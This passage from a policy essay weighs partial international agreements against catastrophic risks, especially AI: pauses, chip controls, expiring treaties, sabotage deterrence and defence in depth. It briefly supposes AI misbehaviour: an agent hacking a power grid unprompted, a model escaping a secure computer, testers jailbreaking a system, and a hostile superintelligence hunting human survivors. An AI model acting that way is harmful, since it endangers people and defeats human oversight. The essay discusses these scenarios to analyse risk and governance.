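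Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, gives a reason to expect the opposite trend. He describes the present world as in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law in secret, the world can't reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets out his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

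One of his imaginary cases is "easy nukes", a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. A treaty between governments would do little, because any one of millions of people could destroy a city. Preventing that would take policing far more intrusive than any today. Better global governance would matter more in cases where the danger comes from states that gain by striking first, or from millions of people who each do a little harm.

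If the hypothesis is true, management within the present order will eventually fail, however well it works now. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing whether one of them will destroy civilisation, but inventions also change the odds for later ones. Better vaccines and sensors could make the next dangerous discovery easier to survive. The hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that risk will fall by itself, but we can't infer from it how soon the present order would fail.

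### When high risk lowers the value of reducing it

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that the risk this century is high, perhaps 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value because humanity's future could be so long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second.

His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, its expected value, counting this century, is *v*/*r*. That is five centuries' worth at a 20% risk and a thousand at 0.1%. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth

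*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives you more to remove, but the future you save is shorter by the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one century. Removing a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

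The result changes if the danger is high now but will soon fall, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. If they survive, each can expect a long and happy life. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

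The table gives Thorstad's figures for an action that removes a tenth of this century's 20% risk. The values are in centuries of human existence.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Risk then falls to 1% a century | Risk then falls to 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

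If the world has to manage its worst dangers forever and can only hold the risk at a high level, each improvement slightly delays a catastrophe that eventually happens anyway. The same improvement is worth far more if someone later makes the danger small, so confidence in an eventual solution is a reason to value management today.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. People are worried because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that this assumes societies spend optimally, whereas countries tend to leave global public goods for others to provide. He also thinks political unity would help less than people hope. Several countries already contain at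 least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply what each of them has at stake by twenty at most. But that could still matter a great deal, because the cost of many precautions exceeds the benefit to a single country by much less than a factor of twenty.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, stresses how uncertain the long-run risk is and quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Given this uncertainty, the higher values in the table can raise the average a lot even if they are unlikely to be right. Suppose you give a 10% chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a 0.1% risk, and otherwise expect a permanent 20% risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, compared with 0.1 if you were certain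 the danger was permanent.

Thorstad's argument also leaves intact the ordinary case for reducing risk. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction from 20% to 18% would save 160 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. A government can find that worthwhile without believing that humanity will last a trillion years.

High risk may also weaken people's motivation to reduce it. People tend to value a benefit less when they may not live to enjoy it, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom*. Parents can partly make up for the risk of their own deaths by having children who will benefit later, but this can't protect a family line against human extinction. In their model, a family that cares about all its generations equally and stays the same size discounts the future at exactly the yearly risk of extinction. When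 people think this risk has risen, they become less patient and find investments in preventing extinction less attractive. This effect is plausible for a research programme that takes fifty years to pay off, but it should matter much less for a measure that makes people safer next month.

### How the actors' risks combine

If most countries accept a restriction and a few refuse, the result depends on how their efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways separate efforts can do so. Under the *total effort* rule, everyone's contributions add up. Under the *weakest link* rule, the smallest contribution determines the result. For example, if the residents of an island each build the sea wall along their own land, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the *best shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts.

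Barrett has applied these categories to global problems. Cutting emissions depends mostly on total effort, so each tonne avoided helps regardless of who else joins. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best shot, since one successful effort is enough.

The rules also affect how much people free ride. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding under the weakest link rule and the most under the best shot rule, as theory predicts. You need a high sea wall even if your neighbour has one, but you can leave deflecting an asteroid to a neighbour who is able to do it. So members have good reasons to do their part in the problems where one holdout does the most damage, provided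 that they trust one another.

Many catastrophic risks fall between the total-effort and weakest-link cases. Any one actor could cause the disaster, but each probably won't. Suppose five developers are building a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

| Developers restrained | Remaining risk | Reduction from the last one restrained |
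|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | |
| 1 | 34% | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 27% | 7.3 points |
| 3 | 19% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | 10% | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 0% | 10.0 points |

Restraining three of the five developers removes more than half of the danger. Restraining the last one is worth the most effort, but restraining the first also makes a large difference. The risk of accidents in laboratories that engineer deadlier pathogens plausibly falls in the same way. If 50 laboratories each had a 0.1% chance a year of starting a pandemic, the combined risk would be about 4.9% a year, and closing 40 of them would lower it to about 1%.

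This result assumes that the developers' risks are independent. If all five rely on the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method is fatally flawed, the risk is 10% whether five developers use it or two. Restraint by some can also make the others more dangerous. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview on *The Precipice*, Ord warned that if one country holds off, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. The two developers that carry on might hire the staff of the other three and take more chances. But restraint would still reduce the total risk unless their individual risks rose from 10% to more than 23%.

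### When one builder is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the strictest view of partial agreements on AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, whoever builds it. Researchers at the same institute drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that a halt must cover all countries to be effective. It estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before the next developer did.

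The strict view follows if each developer is almost certain to cause extinction. If the five developers in the earlier example each had a 95% chance of doing so, restraining three of them would lower the risk only from nearly 100% to 99.75%. Restraining four would still leave a 95% risk. At those odds, a partial agreement achieves almost nothing unless it delays the holdouts.

But Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. That may be right, but at 10% it no longer follows that a halt is useless unless everyone joins. If five developers each posed an independent 10% risk, an agreement that left out only one of them would cut the total risk from 41% to 10%.

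The strict conclusion also follows if the first superintelligence could prevent any later one from doing harm, as many writers on the race assume. Only the first builder's risk would then matter. If that risk is 10% for every developer, the total is 10% whether there are five developers or two, and restraint changes only who finishes first and when. An agreement among the more careful developers could even increase the risk by letting a careless one finish first.

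Both versions also require that a holdout be able to build the dangerous system. Today that takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers, so few actors could do it. Scher and colleagues want every country to join their treaty, but they expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could persuade or stop the rest.

Better algorithms would lengthen the list. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Restrictions on chips alone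 would therefore probably cause a delay of years rather than decades.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

The value of a few extra years before superintelligence depends on what happens during them. Developers may learn how to make AI safer, but people will also keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might eliminate, and humanity will remain exposed to other dangers.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

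That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The figure also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, which nobody has to make, since a government could wait and launch later.

Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait. Let *p* be the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The best delay is

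(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the fraction in the brackets is 1 or less. The idea behind the formula is simple. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of the launch by more than the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. With *m*₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, the formula gives these delays:

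| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

At a 50% risk, the longest delay is justified when safety improves at a moderate rate, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

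Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% death rate is much too high, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. His figure is right for short delays, because the harm of waiting depends on how many people die during the delay, and most people's risk of death comes late in life. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

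Bostrom's more detailed models divide progress into phases. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have the finished system to study, then slow as they solve the easier problems. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If he is right about the phases, an agreement that takes effect late adds more safety per year than one that takes effect now, but it also has to hold when breaking it is most tempting.

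Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Readers discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that people alive today also care about their children and about humanity's future, and that some outcomes could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. His model usefully shows that delay does real harm, but it is a poor guide to policy if extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

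Carlsmith makes the same comparison for humanity as a whole. He puts the existential risk from everything except AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For people alive today, the threshold is somewhat under 1 percentage point, based on the death rate he uses. He thinks safety research could easily achieve reductions of this size each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

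In the example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year removes 2 percentage points, about twenty times the background risk from other dangers. The yearly gain would take almost 30 years to fall to the level of that background risk. This assumes that research continues at the same pace, which is doubtful, and that the other dangers don't grow. Carlsmith notes that AI might make biological attacks easier during a pause, which would make waiting more dangerous. He also criticises advocates who want a pause to last until somebody can prove that superintelligence is safe. At some point, the remaining risk would be falling too slowly to justify another year of exposure to the other dangers.

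These figures can be used to roughly estimate the value of the time a partial agreement might gain. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth of itself each year, six months would remove about 1 percentage point and two years 3.8. The background risk over those two years would be only about 0.2 points, so the agreement would be well worth having even if it then collapsed. If the risk is instead 95% and falls by only a hundredth of itself each year, which is closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, two years would remove just 1.9 points.

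The gain also depends on who builds the system. If a holdout overtakes the developers that paused, the safety research they did helps only if the holdout learns of it and uses it. If the holdout's system would be 4 points more dangerous than theirs, that would cancel the benefit of the two years in the first example. Developers that pause therefore have a strong reason to share their safety research, even with rivals that refused to join them.

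## Strategies that do not need a full agreement

A full agreement would bind everyone, cover every dangerous activity and last as long as the danger. Governments that can't get one can leave out some countries, restrict only a few activities, set an end date, or prepare to limit the damage if prevention fails. Some of these strategies need a rival's consent, while others need only one government or company to act.

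### Clubs that charge outsiders

One way to discourage free riding is to penalize it financially. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that willing countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Each member could reach the price with a tax or a market in permits. The tariff would apply to all goods because its purpose is to get countries to join. A charge based on the carbon in traded goods would miss most emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

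The table gives Nordhaus's estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, if the other rich countries have already joined at $25 a ton.

| | Stay out | Join | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $11.6 billion more in emissions cuts and saves it only $3.4 billion in climate damage. With the tariff, staying out costs it another $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining brings in $36.7 billion because it can then tax imports from the countries still outside. A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Members therefore have a reason to carry out the threat, whereas most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them.

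Nordhaus simulated the club with the world divided into 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, because many countries preferred the tariff to joining. With every region in the club, a $50 price would cut emissions by 36% and a $100 price by 72%. Small tariffs could therefore support substantial cuts, but not net zero unless clean technology became cheaper.

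These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed outsiders to retaliate with tariffs. Every country in their model still joined the club eventually, but the emissions cut depended heavily on who founded it. A club founded by the European Union alone achieved 33% of the cut that the best worldwide carbon price would bring. With the United States as a co-founder, the figure was about 45%, and with China as well, 68%. Taxing the carbon in imports without forming a club achieved only 3.4%.

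A higher tariff on countries that stay out of a climate club can support a higher carbon price within it. In a model by Bourany (2024), the best club sets a carbon price of $110 a ton and a 50% tariff on outsiders. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stay out, presumably because they would lose too much from selling less oil and gas.

The founders must first agree on a carbon price, and the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* expects this to be even harder than agreeing on one at home. They also need large markets, and the United States, one of the largest, has just left the Paris Agreement. The models assume that governments pursue national income, so they leave out leaders who would accept a trade war to avoid giving in to foreign pressure. A tariff would also do little to stop a government from building superintelligence if it expected the technology to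 make it dominant, because it would expect to gain far more than it lost in trade.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's plan for AI also starts with limited membership. Carlsmith describes the 2024 version as an "entente", in which democracies, presumably led by the United States, use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. The coalition first restricts rivals' access to advanced chips, then uses its lead to develop AI more carefully, and finally negotiates from a position of strength. In a document about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues for export controls and for measures against "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic hopes democracies can secure a commanding lead by then and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

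The plan needs cooperation from allied governments, their AI companies and a few suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but not from China. According to the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. So the coalition would start with about 80% of the capacity.

The coalition's advantage in computing is large, but its lead in time is much smaller. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the coalition slowed down by more than that, it would lose the lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe. Trying to gain a longer lead first would mean speeding up.

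The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. He expects China to respond by racing too, and both sides to neglect safety as they compete for a technology that neither can control. This objection is strong against a coalition that races until it has won, but weaker against the plan in Amodei's September essay, which asks the coalition's own companies to slow down, though they can do so only as much as their lead allows.

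A coalition strong enough to restrain everyone else could also abuse its power. Amodei recognises this danger and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, thinks democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Carlsmith worries about any plan that enforces restraint through one coalition's military dominance, even if all its members are democracies. But he also takes seriously the danger that democracies slow down and an authoritarian state gains permanent dominance.

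### Hotlines and bans on single uses

Rivals who won't limit their weapons may still want to avoid fighting by mistake. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took American staff almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. They agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972 and on advance notice of long-range missile launches in 1988.

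When a government sees something alarming, these measures give it another explanation to consider before it responds. They require both rivals to cooperate, but only where the rivals' interests coincide. They do not remove the weapons or the danger of a deliberate attack.

A communication channel between governments can fail even when both sides mean well. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians realised the mistake. A government may also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

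Governments using a channel for AI incidents would also struggle to prove that an incident was an accident. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without instructions from anyone. Washington could tell Beijing that this was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. A convincing explanation would need evidence, such as records of the agent's instructions and actions, and releasing those records might expose American secrets. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on what they will share, but the channel they announced in September does not yet appear to settle this. The Korea Times argues that governments should not improvise crisis procedures, and suggests extending existing economic talks to cover loss of control over AI and AI that improves itself.

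States can go slightly further and ban a single use of a technology. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States and China have also reached an understanding that humans, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which shows that they can agree on a narrow ban. But neither can inspect the other's command software to see whether a human really decides.

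A ban can also leave other routes to the same disaster open. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) points out that AI surveillance could make previously secure nuclear forces vulnerable. If AI could find submarines, for example, a leader might feel forced to launch their missiles before the submarines were destroyed. A ban on AI making launch decisions would provide little protection in this case, because a human would still make the decision.

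### Limits that expire

Some agreements would restrict nearly everything that matters, but only temporarily. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed the most complete plan of this kind. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones. People could keep using today's AI. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

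The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit. Because better algorithms would gradually weaken any cap, Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research into them and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Research is much harder to police than chips. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects everywhere would itself be frightening. He would rely mainly on controlling chips, though he doubts this would work for decades. Scher and colleagues want to be able to wait for decades, because they doubt researchers will learn to make superintelligence safe sooner. They accept that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to rivals.

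The harder design problem is how the halt should end. Finke examined the exit terms of major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end because it had done its job. Most only say how one country can leave. For a limit on AI training, he considered several conditions for raising the limit:

- *A fixed date* is easy to check, but it may arrive before AI is safe. Developers who expect the limit to end can also prepare to speed up as soon as it does.
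- *A period without AI incidents* is weak evidence that more powerful systems would be safe. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident deliberately.
- *Progress in safety* is the most relevant condition, but people will disagree about how much is enough. In one project, no paid tester got an AI system to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

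Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have some time to respond if an outsider started building one.

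This plan has a serious weakness, because a country could end the limit just by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. New START ended in a similar way, when its one permitted extension ran out and no replacement was ready. A limit that continues until the parties agree to lift it would protect better against deadlock, but a government that feared being trapped might never sign it, or might break it later. If the risk from AI is likely to still be high when a temporary limit would expire, it may be worth accepting fewer members to avoid an automatic end.

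Carlsmith identifies another obstacle to ending a halt. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its secret methods to prove that its next system is safe. But a regulator shared by two rival countries would employ people from both, and each government would expect its secrets to reach the other. So the two countries might stop together but have no trusted way to decide when one of them could safely continue.

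### Promises that depend on a condition

A conditional promise can protect a cautious party from being exploited. In the earlier example of two countries racing towards superintelligence, a country that held back while its rival rushed lost 0.17 compared with rushing too, and the belief threshold was 57%. Suppose each country instead promises to hold back only while the other does, and inspectors detect cheating early enough to reduce that loss by nine-tenths. The threshold then falls to

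0.017 / (0.017 + 0.13),

or about 12%. Governments that trusted each other very little could still try holding back. Most of this improvement comes from early detection. If neither side could tell what the other was doing, the condition would not protect anyone.

A promise can also depend on a sign of danger. A company might commit to stop training if a model passes a test of its ability to build biological weapons or escapes from a secure computer. This helps people who disagree about the risk to agree on a policy. Those who think the danger is imaginary can accept the promise because they expect never to have to stop, and those who fear it get a commitment that will apply if they are right.

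But a warning sign can appear too late, and the people who have to stop will have strong reasons to dispute it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed outside testing of advanced models now, with government power to block dangerous ones. It also proposed preparing heavier measures in case AI becomes more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". This sequence is sensible, but without a measurable trigger, people could argue indefinitely about whether AI had reached that point.

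The Korea Times reports that nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds that trigger extra caution, but the companies share no benchmark. One company might therefore stop while a rival with an equally dangerous model carried on. Companies can also change their own thresholds, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to hold back dangerous AI. A condition written into law or a treaty would be harder to drop once it started to cost money.

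### Restraint by one developer

One of the two ways Carlsmith describes for a developer to hold back alone is "burning a lead", in which the leader uses its advantage to work on safety and resumes development before its rivals catch up. This needs nobody else's permission and doesn't concentrate power in a new authority. But a developer with a seven-month lead can gain at most seven months this way, and less if it can't tell exactly how close its rivals are. The strategy can also encourage racing, because a company may claim that it has to hurry now to be able to slow down later.

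The second is dropping out, which means slowing down or stopping even though others will move ahead. A developer might do this because it refuses to be the one that risks destroying humanity, or because it wants to reduce the pressure on its rivals. It could still do safety research and give the results away. But the developers that stay in the race remain as dangerous as before, and the one that left has little influence over how the most powerful systems work. If the most careful developers leave, those still at the front will be less careful on average.

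Self-restraint has worked better among scientists than among commercial rivals. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms, with keeping research from getting too far ahead of safety. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two crashes killed 346 people. AI companies are much closer to Boeing's position than to the biologists', so restraint by one of them is more likely to last weeks or months than years.

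### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other by threats, without agreeing to anything. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how this could work for AI. States would watch each other's most advanced AI projects. If one state seemed close to an AI that could give it dominance, the others would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If each state expected this response, none would try for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

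The strategy requires no treaty or trust, and states already have spies, hackers and missiles, and a reason to use them. But Carlsmith considers it "dangerously unstable", partly because it stops working if a country learns to defend its projects.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading. A country with missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it has no need to strike early. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, and it may not know how close the rival is, so it has reason to attack early. The rival then has reason to hide its work and finish quickly. Relying on sabotage fails Schelling's test because it increases the advantage of moving first.

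Past sabotage has delayed weapons programmes more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and some historians think this pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret nuclear programme. Attacks on AI projects could similarly lead a government to divide its chips among many hidden sites. A strike on another great power's data centres could also start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

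The threat of attack may be more useful as support for an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that states could build approved data centres where other states could attack them, so that if one country expelled the inspectors, the others could still stop it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited the defences that could have protected either superpower from retaliation.

### Preparing for prevention to fail

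Governments can also reduce the harm from a catastrophe without agreeing on how to stop it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience helps some people survive and rebuild if it does. They write the probability of extinction as

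*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an engineered disease starts a serious outbreak this century. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and then a 10% chance that nobody survives in the long run. The risk of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%.

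| Measure | Risk of global catastrophe | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Halve the chance of an outbreak | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve the chance that it becomes global | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve the chance that nobody survives | 10% | 0.5% |
| Do all three | 2.5% | 0.125% |

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so a planner should ask which is cheapest to halve. Response is nearly useless against a large asteroid, because the impact affects the whole world at once. Deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies makes more sense. When all three layers can help, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each, since the cheapest improvements in any one layer eventually run out.

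The table also shows that resilience measures such as shelters and seed banks can make extinction less likely without doing anything to prevent the catastrophe itself. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today should therefore prefer prevention and early response to measures that help only a few survivors.

Many of these measures need less cooperation than arms control. A country can stockpile masks or store grain on its own and get much of the benefit. But it can't protect itself completely. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best survive different global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range of dangers, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries.

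The layers can also interfere with one another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a disease but delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb at one airport caused planes to divert to Tenerife, where crowding blocked the usual taxiing route. Two of the planes collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

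Resilience is weakest against an intelligent enemy. Unlike a virus, a hostile superintelligence could look for people in shelters, anticipate survival plans and defeat them. If such an AI had gained the power to kill most people, the chance that it could kill everyone might be close to 100%, and hardly anything could reduce it. So defence in depth is a much better strategy for pandemics and crop failures than for the worst AI scenarios, though it could still help against people who use weaker AI to cause disasters.

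Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has since 2023 promoted a related strategy of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of many diseases, whoever created them, and more secure software would stop many attackers. People would buy these things for their ordinary benefits, so the strategy avoids much of the free-rider problem. It fails if attack remains easier than defence, as in Bostrom's example of nuclear weapons that anyone could make. Some defences, such as missile defences, can also alarm rivals because they look like preparation for a first strike.

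### What makes a fuller agreement easier or harder

Partial measures help most when they provide something that a later agreement would need. Inspectors could use a registry of AI chips to find out where to look. An incident channel would give officials practice in exchanging evidence, and a temporary limit could bring in funding for an organisation that continues after the limit ends. Scher and colleagues want to reach their treaty in stages that build the institutions and procedures it needs, even though they think only the final stage would provide enough protection.

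A club's entry rules matter too. Any country can join Nordhaus's club by putting a price on carbon, and the club's penalties give outsiders a reason to do so. China can't join a coalition of democracies without changing its system of government, so unless the coalition offers it another way to escape the chip restrictions, it will gain nothing by behaving well on safety.

*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. Governments often negotiate with countries they have insulted, so the study is weak evidence about leaders. But hostile language can make a later agreement harder to defend at home, especially where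 voters or legislators must approve it.

Amodei could reply that China will negotiate more seriously once it knows it can't win. That is possible, but the history of the Baruch Plan suggests that a country may also refuse limits until it has caught up. Chip restrictions slow China now, but they also give it a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Plans to verify an AI treaty depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips, and a separate Chinese supply chain would make secret production much harder to detect.

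Sabotage probably does the most damage to later cooperation, because each side learns to hide what inspectors would need to see. Easy measures can also hinder cooperation. Liu and colleagues warn that politicians may adopt a simple fix for its symbolic value and neglect the harder work. This is a reason to judge a hotline partly by whether officials use it to prepare the next step.

A coalition could avoid some of these problems by publishing its terms in advance. It might promise to relax specified chip controls if China admitted inspectors to its largest data centres and accepted the same training limits as the coalition's own companies. If China refused, the coalition would be no worse off than under its present plan. But American leaders would have to be willing to honour the offer, even if it meant giving up part of their lead.

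## Whether pessimism helps cause the failure it predicts

A government that is certain its rival would reject an offer has little reason to make one. The rival, seeing no offer, concludes that it was right not to expect any. People who say that the world will never coordinate against catastrophic risks may therefore help make that true.

### The run on the bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives the standard account of such predictions. A self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief about a situation and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Merton imagines a rumour in 1932 that a healthy bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, which ruins the bank. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit.

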